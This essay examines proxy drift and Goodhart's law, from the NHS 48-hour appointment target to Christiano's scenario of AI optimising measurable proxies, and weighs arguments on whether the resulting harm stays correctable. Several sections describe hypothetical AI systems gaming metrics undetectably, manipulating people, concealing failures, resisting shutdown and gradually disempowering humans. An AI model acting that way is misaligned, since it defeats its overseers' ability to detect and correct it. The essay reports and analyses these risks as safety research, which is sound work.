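# Whether a slow drift toward measurable proxies would remain reversible

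## Proxies, drift and the dispute over correction

A proxy is a measurable quantity that an institution uses in place of a goal it cannot easily measure when it hands out rewards, draws up rankings or makes decisions. Education ministries want children to learn but count test scores, and police chiefs want less crime but count reported crimes. A proxy can stop tracking its goal, and people judged by the proxy then have a reason to pursue it and neglect the goal. Economists and sociologists have described this many times, but they have not settled whether a society can always reverse it. On one view, the damage is ordinary, and societies notice and repair it. On another, repair could become impossible once powerful artificial intelligence (AI) pursues the proxies.

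### The 48-hour appointment

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is a small and fairly complete example. In 2000 the government promised that by 2004 every patient would be able to see a general practitioner (GP, the family doctor) within 48 hours. From April 2004, practices that could show they were meeting the target received a payment under the contract described in *Improving access for patients*. Ward (2005), in *The patient will see you now*, put the average payment at £3,875 a year.

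The goal was for patients to see a doctor when they needed one, and the proxy was the wait between the phone call and the consultation. Some practices found that they could shorten this wait by refusing to book beyond the next day. If a receptionist offers only today's and tomorrow's slots, every appointment falls within 48 hours, but a patient who wants next Thursday, perhaps because she has to arrange childcare, is told to ring again next Wednesday.

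Closing the appointment book is gaming, which means raising a proxy by means that do not serve the goal. A practice manager could still do it in good faith. Many GPs had adopted a model called Advanced Access, which tries to match appointments to demand day by day and which, according to *Patient experience of access to primary care*, had worked well in the United States. The health department's own maxim was "do today's work today".

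It is also unclear how much faster patients really saw a doctor. The department reported that everyone could now expect to see a GP within two working days, compared with half of patients in 1997. But in a survey published in August 2004 by the Healthcare Commission, the NHS inspectorate, only 54% said they had seen one that quickly. Patient choice explained some of that gap, since 41% of those who waited a day or more wanted a particular doctor, but Ward noted that just as many had waited because no doctor was free sooner.

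Proxy drift is a gradual shift of effort toward a proxy and away from the goal it was meant to serve. Correction undoes the drift by changing, demoting or dropping the proxy because it no longer serves the goal. In this case the first steps toward correction came quickly. A voter confronted the prime minister, Tony Blair, about the booking problem on television during the 2005 election campaign. That September, Public Finance's *Too few GPs real cause of appointment chaos* (2005) reported a survey of 117,000 patients, 30% of whom could not book a GP more than two days ahead. Ministers promised tighter checks, and the department set up a scheme that paid practices for letting patients book in advance.

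Doctors were unimpressed. The British Medical Association blamed a shortage of GPs, which no booking rule would cure, and *The Blair backlash* (Fitzpatrick, 2005) argued that central interference had produced the rigidity. The repair was, after all, a second proxy added to the first. But anyone who rang a surgery could find the fault without special knowledge.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the original version: any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". The better-known version comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on auditing in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it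 ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than Goodhart's, which describes only a tendency, in regularities that held before anyone tried to use them for control. A short wait was presumably some evidence of a well-run practice before the bonus, but once it earned money, it could just as easily mean that the practice had closed its appointment book.

### Why regulators need proxies, and how proxies fail

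John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that it is very often impossible to reward a goal directly instead of using a proxy. Their paper collects cases from school testing, corporate bonuses, machine learning, drug addiction and the mating of birds, and describes them all in the same four terms. The regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents, which may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. The goal is the state the regulator is trying to bring about, and the proxy is the property of each agent that the regulator uses to approximate that goal. For GP appointments, the regulator was the health department and the agents were the practices. A market can also be a regulator, since it rewards firms by their profits without anybody deciding that it should.

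Three limits push any regulator toward proxies. One is what the regulator can observe, which John and colleagues call legibility. Their main example is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials wanted fewer rats because they feared bubonic plague. Nobody could continuously count the living rats, and even a perfect count would not have shown which rat catcher deserved the credit. The officials paid for dead rats instead, because they could count those.

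Designing a proxy that perfectly captured a complicated goal would also require predicting everything an agent might do and everything that might follow from it. No regulator can do this, so every proxy has loopholes that nobody has found yet. When the heaps of rat corpses became a nuisance, the Hanoi officials switched to a bounty of one cent per tail. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers were releasing them to breed, and some residents began farming rats for their tails.

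The last limit comes from having to choose. A regulator that must pick the better of any two options, and do so consistently (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), has to rank all the options in a single order, which amounts to scoring them on one scale. The score may combine a lot of information, and nobody has to write it down; a committee that chooses consistently behaves as though it had one. John and colleagues concede that some goals, especially social ones, do not fit on such a scale. They claim only that, to the extent a regulator wants consistent decisions, it will end up with something that works like a single number.

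If they are right, correction must usually mean replacing a bad proxy with a less bad one, probably more than once, rather than getting rid of proxies.

In John and colleagues' account, proxies go wrong because a proxy and its goal have overlapping but different causes. Some actions serve both, as when a medical practice hires another doctor, which shortens waits and improves care. Some serve only the goal, such as a long consultation with a chronically ill patient, which does not improve waiting times. Others raise only the proxy. When Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, paid its typists by the keystroke, they apparently tapped a single key repeatedly during their lunch hours.

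The regulator rewards the proxy, hoping to encourage actions that serve both the proxy and the goal. But a typist paid by the keystroke earns as much for tapping keys at lunch as for typing a letter, and actions that raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort. People therefore shift effort toward them, sometimes away from unrewarded work that served only the goal. In Hanoi, the bounty on rats directly increased their number, because people bred them to collect it. When officials cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their stock and the rat population surged.

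This pressure appears only if the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are many routes to the proxy that partly bypass the goal. From the second condition, John and colleagues infer that the more causally complex a system is, the less likely it is that the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal. They offer some theoretical support for this but say that nobody has tested it rigorously. They also point out that no one has to intend the failure. If a regulator keeps the agents with high scores and discards the rest, whatever produces high scores will spread, which is how the same failure arises in machine-learning systems and in peacocks.

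However, the model predicts only pressure toward failure, and John and colleagues insist that this does not guarantee failure. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that agents cannot raise one without the other. Some inflate but stay informative. For example, marks may rise everywhere while better students still get better marks. A regulator may be able to tolerate a noisy measure. In other cases the regulator itself faces consequences, as when a firm that pays for worthless sales starts losing money. Their term "proxy failure" covers any divergence between proxy and goal, not only a total breakdown.

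Hennessy and Goodhart model a case in which everybody games the proxy and it remains usable. Suppose a lender scores applicants on some characteristic, to which the scoring formula gives the weight β. An applicant can inflate the characteristic by an amount a, at a cost of ca²/2. This adds βa to the applicant's score, and the applicant does best by choosing a = β/c, so gaming grows with the weight on the characteristic and shrinks as faking gets more expensive. Every applicant's score then rises by β²/c, and a lender who knows this can subtract it and predict as accurately as before. The applicants still pay for faking that misleads no one, and any applicant who stopped would be worse off, because the lender marks down honest scores along with inflated ones.

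The correction depends on the lender knowing what it costs to fake the measure, and on that cost being the same for everyone. A regulator can often allow for gaming, but only if they understand how agents are doing it.

### Christiano's scenario and the two views

In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described how regulators might permanently lose that understanding. The scenario in Part I, "You get what you measure", requires only AI that is very good at raising whatever number people give it, whereas Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves and may bring on a sudden collapse.

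The argument starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for whatever would get him to vote for her. These methods suit any goal that people can measure over a short time. Trial and error is not enough to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, given the kind of society he hopes to live in, because no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. Christiano lists similar pairs: reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, raising someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper and increasing real control over resources.

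Easy goals already have the advantage. Machine learning widens it, Christiano argues, because it lets people search through enormous numbers of strategies for the ones that move a measure. At present human beings who think and talk about the future they want still have a strong hand in steering toward it. Christiano expects that hand to weaken relative to reasoning that trial and error has honed, and gives four examples of where the proxies would lead:

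- Corporations pursue profit as a proxy for value to consumers. In the end they earn it mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to do something in the world with the proceeds. Their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have.
- Police forces drive down complaints and drive up the public's sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
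- Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and they keep up the appearance by undermining people's ability to perceive the problems at all.

When profit rises through theft, the victims may at least notice. With the investors, the police and the legislators, the gaming distorts the information that people would use to detect it. An NHS patient who could not book for next Thursday knew there was a problem, but a citizen who has read that complaints are falling, and whose own complaint was never recorded, is less able to tell that something is wrong.

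Christiano expects people to cope "for a while" by recognising the problems, improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions against manipulation. But as the system grows more complicated, repairing proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then hand the repairs to trial and error too, which needs a measure of success, so the repairs also come to follow a proxy. Later, large attempts at reform meet resistance from what the essay calls "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, popular movements for reform are badly aimed, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

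Christiano's scenario presents no data, and it assumes that people fail at "intent alignment", the task of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano also allowed there that the period Part I describes could look quite brief to an onlooker, because AI progress might by then be very fast. "Slow" here means slow compared with a sudden takeover, and there may be little calendar time left for repair.

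One view is that drift toward proxies does ordinary harm, which societies notice and repair. For example, patients complain, a minister changes the payment system, agents find a new way to game it, and another repair follows. Powerful AI may speed up both the gaming and the repairs, but on this view people can still make the repairs.

The permanence view is that proxy drift under powerful AI could pass a point after which nobody can correct it, because people would no longer understand what had gone wrong, would lack the power to change it, or would have only evidence already distorted by gaming of the proxies. Someone who holds this view can accept that every earlier drift was reversible.

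Partial human control may not last long. Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano in the comments on the essay, expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it immediately to make better-aligned AI, and to largely reverse harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he expected them to keep losing control until they had almost none over the future.

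## What it means for a drift to be reversible

Suppose an education ministry has ranked schools for ten years by their pupils' scores on a reading test. Teachers have drilled children on short passages with multiple-choice questions, and the children have read few whole books. The ministry then abolishes the ranking. Has it reversed the drift?

"Reversible" can refer to removing the proxy, restoring the past or keeping the ability to choose, and a society can have one without the others. If a ministry scraps its reading test, it removes the proxy with a single decision, but it doesn't restore the earlier state, because nobody will reteach the pupils who have already left. Similarly, Hanoi's officials cancelled their rat bounty and ended up with more rats. Whether people can choose again depends on whether they still know what good reading is, still have teachers who can teach it, and can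 still make the ministry listen. If the last people able to judge reading without the test have already retired, the ministry will have no way of telling whether the next measure is any better.

Requiring a drift to be undone exactly is too strict a standard for reversibility, because it makes every drift permanent, including the 48-hour appointment. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs one way, so any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, gives a looser definition of reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a ...". By this definition, a school system that teaches reading well again has recovered, even with different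 teachers and books.

Some losses have no substitute. Sunstein notes that people who mourn an extinct species mean that something unique is gone, and a child's years at school are probably irreplaceable in the same way. But supporters of the recoverable-cost view, which treats drift as ordinary and repairable, can accept that those years are lost. They disagree with the permanence view mostly about whether people keep the ability to choose again.

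### Delayed, costly and impossible correction

People often call a drift irreversible when it could still be corrected. The correction may only be delayed, meaning that people could make it now but have not, perhaps because the next election is two years off. Or it may require them to give up something else they value. A drift is irreversible only if nobody could correct it, whatever they gave up.

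Environmental scientists have had the same trouble with the word. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 articles that used the concept substantively and found that about three-quarters never defined it. Some authors called a change irreversible if nothing could ever undo it, as with extinction, while others meant that it couldn't be undone within a period that matters to people. The UN climate panel's glossary takes the second approach and counts a changed state as irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest".

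Proxy drift is hardly ever irreversible in the categorical sense, because measures are human conventions that people can in principle drop. The permanence view requires only the weaker claim that a drift can become effectively irreversible, the phrase Sunstein uses for the clear-cutting of an ancient redwood forest. A proxy drift would be effectively irreversible if the people who wanted to correct it could not do so with the means they could expect to have, within the time that mattered to them. Anyone who makes this claim therefore has to specify which people, what means and how long. A drift that takes sixty years to undo is permanent for most of the adults living through it, though historians might later regard it as temporary.

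There is also a risk of calling a drift irreversible too readily. Buhr and colleagues observe that "irreversible" can express a decision that something would cost too much to reverse. A society that could pay for a correction but prefers to spend the money elsewhere still has the ability to choose, though it may have chosen badly.

### Four conditions of correction

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge set two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. As quoted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and it must be possible to change it. For proxies, it helps to split the second condition into three parts. Correction then has four conditions: recognition of the failure, a usable alternative, the power to impose it, and a transition that people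 can bear.

A proxy can be dropped without anyone recognizing that it is a poor measure. A ministry might cancel its reading test only to save money. That would not count as correction, and such a ministry will cut good tests as readily as bad ones. Recognition is the condition that is not met in Christiano's example of the police.

John and colleagues argue that regulators can rarely reward a goal directly, so abandoning a proxy requires an alternative. A university that distrusts its entrance exam but has to pick 500 students from 5,000 applicants will keep using the exam until it has another way to choose. The alternative may be another number, somebody's judgement or even a lottery, as long as people prefer it to the exam.

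Leverage is the ability of people harmed by a proxy to make those who control it change it. NHS patients had leverage because they were voters. Leverage looks less clearly necessary than the other conditions, since people in charge sometimes change a measure unprompted. A firm that stops paying bonuses for worthless sales because it is losing money still has leverage, since the bonus scheme harms it and it can change the scheme. A benevolent ruler who drops a bad measure out of sympathy is harder to reconcile with the condition. Strictly, then, correction requires only that somebody who wants the change can impose it. But people without leverage depend on the ruler staying benevolent and learning of the harm.

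Finally, people may understand the failure, have a replacement ready and be able to vote it through, but still be unable to make the change. Replacing a school test means retraining teachers and buying new materials, which a poor school district may not be able to afford. For some years, employers also cannot compare applicants who took the old test with those who took the new one.

Each condition is necessary, with that qualification about leverage, but together they do not seem to be sufficient. In a hypothetical town, everyone agrees that the reading test has failed. A third of the residents want schools to produce people who love books, a third want employees who can follow a technical manual, and a third want citizens who can see through a politician's speech. Each group has a workable assessment. The elected school board can adopt any of the three by majority vote, and the town can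 afford to switch at any time.

Now suppose the first group ranks the assessments in the order books, manuals, speeches; the second ranks them manuals, speeches, books; and the third ranks them speeches, books, manuals. Two-thirds of the town then prefer books to manuals, two-thirds prefer manuals to speeches, and two-thirds prefer speeches to books. Whichever assessment the board adopts, a majority wants to replace it with another. The board can change the measure every year without correcting anything, because the town as a whole has no goal for the measure to serve. If each group has a veto instead, the test may stay in place even though nobody defends it.

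Collingridge hoped that experts on opposite sides of a dispute could agree by appealing to shared "background values". Genus and Stirling reply in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people can contest those values too. The list could be amended to require that all four conditions hold for a single goal that enough people share, but this would add a fifth condition, which neither evidence nor money can guarantee. Even without a shared goal, the town has kept its ability to choose again. A bad proxy that survives because people disagree about what they want is therefore weak evidence for the permanence view.

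### A window that closes

The conditions also have to hold at the same time, and some may fade while people wait for others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that correcting a proxy takes 10 units of resources today, and that this amount grows by 15% a year as more of the institution comes to depend on the proxy. The growth may come partly from increasing returns, meaning that each new user makes the measure more useful to the others. Suppose also that society can devote 40 units to the correction today, but that this capacity shrinks by 5% a year as skilled people leave and budgets go elsewhere.

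After t years the correction costs 10 × 1.15^t and society can pay 40 × 0.95^t. The two are equal when

t = ln(40/10) / ln(1.15/0.95) ≈ 7.3 years,

at which point both stand at about 27.6 units. If people recognise the failure in year 5, the correction costs 20 units and they have 31. If they recognise it in year 9, it costs 35 and they have 25. Correction was easily affordable at the start in both cases, and only the date of recognition differs.

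The result depends heavily on how fast the cost grows. At 30% a year, the window closes after 4.4 years, so people who notice in year 5 are too late. At 5% a year, they have almost 14 years. If the cost fell by 5% a year, in step with the ability to pay, the window would never close. Powerful AI could plausibly raise the growth rate by tying more decisions to the measure, or lower it by making replacements cheaper to design. The model assumes smooth change and ignores hysteresis, in which a system fails to return to its earlier state after the pressure on it has gone.

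### Collingridge's dilemma

People who act early to correct a drift may not know what to correct. This is part of what Collingridge called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms well enough to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harms, but so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them as well.

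A new school test is in a similar position. In its first year, a ministry can change it with a memo, but teachers have not yet learned to game it. Ten years later the gaming is obvious, but the test is harder to change because textbooks, teacher training and university admissions have been built around it.

Collingridge proposed making decisions that are easy to correct, because he thought better prediction would not solve this problem. In such a decision, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the harm it does is small and soon undone. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge found that the hardest technologies to correct have long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Competition makes correction harder still, because rivals work on perfecting the same approach and stop exploring others. Applied to proxies, the advice would be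 to try a measure in a few districts, attach little money to it and keep the older form of assessment running alongside. This is expensive because the ministry gives up economies of scale, and for a while it also cannot compare all its schools on one measure.

Croy objects that Collingridge needs predictions that the dilemma rules out. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor it, so a designer told to take the most correctable path could not have known which path that was. Croy adds that the mistakes might turn out to be trivial, and that speed may matter more than flexibility in an emergency, such as the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy's more modest proposal is that knowledge comes in degrees and that at least some of the options people are developing should be easy to correct.

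The objection is weaker for proxies than for new technologies, because people have seen enough measures fail to know roughly what to expect. A ministry that introduces a high-stakes test today can predict that teachers will teach to it, but it is less able to predict what an AI system would do to raise the scores.

### What the ability to choose again is worth

Croy also asks how much anyone should give up to keep a decision correctable, and economists had worked out part of an answer before Collingridge wrote. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to loggers while the benefits of each were still uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and showed that planners who treat the average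 outcome as certain will make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk. Waiting has an extra value, usually called option value, because the planner may learn something and can still act on it.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out in a two-period model. K is the benefit in the second period of keeping the forest, and D is the benefit of having developed the land. A planner who waits, learns the truth and then picks the better course can expect E[max(K, D)], the average of the better outcomes. A planner who waits but learns nothing has to choose by the averages and can expect only max(E[K], E[D]). The first amount is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the option value.

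Suppose a ministry is considering whether to close its school inspectorate and rely on test scores alone. Once the inspectors have left, nobody can bring them back together. Relying on scores will later turn out either 10 units better than keeping the inspectors or 8 units worse, with equal chances. The average is a gain of 1, so a ministry that looks only at this average will close the inspectorate. If it first waits a year to find out which case holds, it can close the inspectorate in the good case and gain 10, or keep it in the bad case and lose nothing, for an average gain of 5. The option to wait is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4 units, and the ministry should close the inspectorate now only if doing so saves more than that during the year of waiting.

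Arrow and Fisher, and also Henry, established their result for all-or-nothing choices like this one, or for benefits that rise in a straight line. Economists later disputed how far it extends to choices about how much to invest. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, concluded that it holds widely and that the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

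The result does not always favour caution because, as Sunstein stresses, every option may bring irreversible losses. Cutting emissions uses up capital that nobody can recover, and a ministry that delays a useful test leaves some children in bad schools that the test would have exposed.

Option value also depends on learning. Fisher points out that the freedom to postpone a decision is valuable only to someone who learns by waiting, and that what they learn is valuable only if they are still free to act. The ministry's 4 units come entirely from finding out whether the scores can be trusted. To find out, it needs an audit measure, which is a measurement of the goal that carries no reward, so those measured have little reason to game it. If the scores are the only evidence and schools are gaming them, the ministry knows no more after a year than it did before. It still chooses by the averages,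 so its option was worth nothing. The investors in Christiano's scenario are in much the same position, because they can sell their shares whenever they like but their advisers control what they find out.

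## The arguments for permanence and for recovery

In the late 1940s the American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a practical way to find the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He had access to some of the first modern computers and used one to plan his diet. He collected the data with care, but the first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet contained 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he went back to choosing his food by common sense.

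A pseudonymous critic, grue_slinky, argued against Christiano's scenario in 2019. People with a new method apply it as widely as they can, grue_slinky argued, but they soon notice where it fails to solve the problem they care about and stop using it there. These experiments rarely do harm on a large scale. People still value love, honour and justice, although somebody in 1950 might have worried that people would forget them in the age of the algorithm.

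Dantzig's diet easily met the four conditions of correction. The answer was plainly absurd, he had ordinary food to go back to, nobody could overrule him, and he lost nothing by changing his mind. He also saw the plan before following it. A reply to grue_slinky stressed this last point, arguing that early algorithms gave advice people could ignore, whereas the systems in Christiano's scenario act on their own and may do something unexpected before anybody notices. The story is therefore better evidence about AI that gives advice than about AI that acts on its own.

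### Reasons to expect recovery

AI may also make people better at steering. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised the scenario in 2021, pointed out that Google optimises its search engine mainly for things it can easily measure, but search still gives people far better access to information than they had before. Ngo thought an automated economy might be easier to understand than the present one, because planners could track many quantities that are now hidden. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, commented under Christiano's essay that the scenario seems to assume human reasoning will stay as powerful as it is now, although people could use AI to improve it.

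Christiano agreed with Ngo that AI could help people enormously, but he was concerned about how much influence people would have relative to automated systems pursuing other ends. If those systems gain just as much from better AI, human intentions can count for less and less even while people become richer and better informed.

Carl Shulman goes further, arguing that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo bad proxies. A commenter, SoerenMind, replied that a partly aligned system might pursue the wrong goal in this work too. The plan works if people can check the AI's proposed solutions, but in that case supervising AI was fairly easy to begin with. Shulman also only partly supports the view that the harm would be recoverable, because he thinks intermediate outcomes are unstable and could shift in either direction. He could imagine one lasting mixture,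 in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stay under human control.

The best-known general case for recovery is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect advanced AI to spread slowly, think that AI progress has speed limits, and hold that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment. If they are right, institutions will come to depend on AI-driven proxies over decades, and any loss of the ability to correct them will be gradual. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of forecasters, disputes all three claims.

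Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean trivial. They recommend policies that make society more resilient, so they do not expect recovery to happen by itself. They would also give low priority to risks they class as speculative, and the AI Futures Project disputes this step too. The permanence view would presumably count as speculative, because so much of it is forecast.

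### The case for permanence, premise by premise

Two later works try to explain why the drift Christiano described would last. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, asked how it could end in lock-in, a state that persists although many would prefer another, because leaving it costs too much or nobody is able to leave. Clarke proposed five mechanisms:

- collective action problems, in which each actor does better by carrying on, whatever the others do;
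- regulatory capture, in which people who profit from a system win over the officials who should restrain it;
- genuine ambiguity about whether anything is wrong;
- dependency and deskilling, in which people come to rely on AI and lose the abilities they would need to replace it;
- opposition from the AI systems themselves.

Clarke relies on dependency and opposition to explain why the failure might become permanent, since the other mechanisms might only delay repair.

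*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees this. People control these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and unintentionally, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. On this account, both kinds of control weaken as AI replaces that labour, and AI will also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money buys political influence, which can be used to make more money. If several systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes.

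Together with Christiano's essay, these works yield an argument with six premises. A reader who thought each premise 80% likely, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument a probability of about 26% (0.8⁶). The premises probably support one another, which would raise the figure, but modest doubts about each of six premises can add up to substantial doubt about the whole argument.

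*Premise 1 (empirical): AI improves faster at raising proxies than at serving goals that are hard to measure.*

Tobias Baumann, commenting under Christiano's essay, objected that people and organisations already pursue whatever is easy to measure, and that an AI with general intelligence should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Grue_slinky asked why anyone should single out measurability when machine learning had other weaknesses that could do as much damage. For instance, a country's GDP is easy to measure, but an AI has at most a few hundred data points for learning how to raise it.

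Christiano conceded to Baumann that AI need not be biased toward measurable goals. He was predicting what would go wrong with machine learning as people practise it, which mostly means trying many things and doing more of what works. He later told Ngo that even if an AI understands what it is doing, developers still choose between systems by their results, and they cannot select for results they cannot see. The premise therefore depends on how developers train AI, and better methods could make it false.

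*Premise 2 (empirical): Competition makes institutions hand decisions to these systems, even when people inside them know the proxies are poor.*

Clarke gives the example of a police department that uses an algorithm to predict crime. Its chief may believe that the algorithm is biased against people of colour. But the department cannot afford enough staff to do the work fairly by hand, and the chief's career suffers if reported crime rises. Companies that profit from an algorithm can also lobby to keep it. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the American government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules.

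This pressure can also operate when AI works with people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots in practice, argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects their members' values less and less, important work could drift from human values while people still do part of it.

Shah doubted the police example because, if the choice is between less crime with a biased algorithm and more crime with biased officers, it is not obvious which people would prefer on reflection. Clarke accepted the point, and it implies that handing over decisions is not always drift. Ngo doubted the pressure itself, pointing out that the biggest technology companies held huge cash reserves and that governments already regulated finance, health care and education to prevent much smaller harms. Ngo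 also did not fear politicians optimising too hard for re-election, and would have been happy to see voters scrutinise laws at all.

Rivalry between states is harder to dismiss. Ngo wrote in 2021 that the United States did not seem very concerned about falling behind China, but that remark is now out of date. Jedlička (2026) reports in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the American administration sees the country's network of technology companies, investors and government agencies as critical to its lead in AI and its military dominance. Jedlička adds that China is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes.

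The economic cost to a country of keeping people in charge matters much more if it recurs every year than if it comes only once. Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues think it mostly comes once, because after people have solved alignment, an AI can compete as hard as any rival's and still let its owners decide how to use the gains. Defenders reply that a less careful rival gains ground every week that people insist on staying in control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries start out equal, and the careful one grows by 10% a year while its rival grows by 12%. After fifty years the rival's economy is about two and a half times as large. If control instead causes a single loss of 20% and the two then grow at the same rate, the careful country's economy stays at four-fifths the size of its rival's.

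*Premise 3 (empirical): People lose the ability to tell that the drift is harmful.*

Clarke argues that health statistics, economic growth and reported life satisfaction will all look excellent because AI is raising those numbers. Anyone who thinks the world is fine can point to them, while a doubter may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Misinformation can make this worse without persuading anybody, just by distracting people who are trying to work out what is wrong.

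When people game a measure, there are usually witnesses. Clarke cites CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime. Reported crime in New York was down 80% one year, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. Shah thought that AI might leave even more evidence, since researchers can inspect a neural network more easily than a brain. He expected AI systems to replace individual staff before they replaced whole institutions, and to communicate with one another in ordinary language. A commenter called Ofer replied that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but nobody can question the algorithm that ranks posts on Facebook. People can now question a language model about its choices, which weakens the contrast, although its answer may not describe how it made them.

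Donald Hobson, another commenter, gave a simple example of repair. An AI that is supposed to reduce crime makes the crime report form longer, so fewer people finish it. People quickly see what has happened and patch the system. Hobson found this reassuring, because the AI would need many rounds of patching before it hit on a method that nobody noticed. But each patch removes only a trick that people can see. A long series of successful repairs may therefore amount to a search for gaming that nobody can detect, and people could not tell from their record of success how far that search had gone.

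*Premise 4 (empirical): Institutions stop needing people, and people stop practising the skills they would need to take over again.*

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the governments and ideologies that did terrible things needed people. That need left people some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. An economy or a government that ran on AI would lack that limit. Clarke adds that a society in which most doctors and lawyers are AI systems would probably save money by closing most of its medical and law schools.

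To show how dependency works, Clarke imagines researchers discovering that electricity will make the long-run future worse. People would study ways to modify the grid and would try to refute the research, but they would be unlikely to give up electricity, because that would destabilise society.

However, people who depend on electricity can still regulate it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes people's influence at a given time from the probability that they have lost it for good. It holds that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Dependence alone does not establish either condition. Several critics of Kulveit and colleagues add that people would still own the companies and hold public office, and would make sure that AI served them.

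Defenders answer that people can keep formal ownership after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Critics reasonably reply that British kings noticed they were losing their powers. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed, and Parliament later drove out James II. If powerful people resist as hard as those kings did, the loss of control will be noticeable and possibly violent.

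*Premise 5 (partly empirical): Attempts at reform fail, because the institutions that might correct a drift have drifted too and because AI systems resist.*

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good, so people may be wrong to expect one institution to restrain another, as a government does when it regulates an industry. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. They also argue that fixing the problem in one area can move it to another. If a government protects its citizens from harmful AI-made culture by deciding what anyone may publish, the citizens come to depend on the government for their understanding of the world.

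Clarke expects AI systems to resist attempts to switch them off, because such attempts would lower the scores they are pursuing. How far they would go depends on how general they are. An AI police service that had to minimise complaints by the end of each day might offer better protection to people who did not complain, but would have no reason to mount a long campaign against complaining. A more general system might cut the funding for research into its replacement or divide its opponents over side issues.

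Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in their account only make matters worse, whereas in the past people have interpreted what was happening to them, organised, and changed course. Ngo argued against Christiano's image of millions of systems resisting reform on the grounds that systems pursuing different simple goals should mostly cancel one another out.

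Ngo's objection seems weaker than it first appears, because systems with nothing else in common could all score worse if people switched them off. Jedlička's is more serious, and Kulveit and colleagues answer it only in part. They consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence states and culture in favour of replacing people. But Jedlička argues for a wider range of possible futures, and he includes path dependence and lock-in among the neglected mechanisms. People who recognise a failure and oppose it would still need an alternative, the power to impose it and the money to pay for it.

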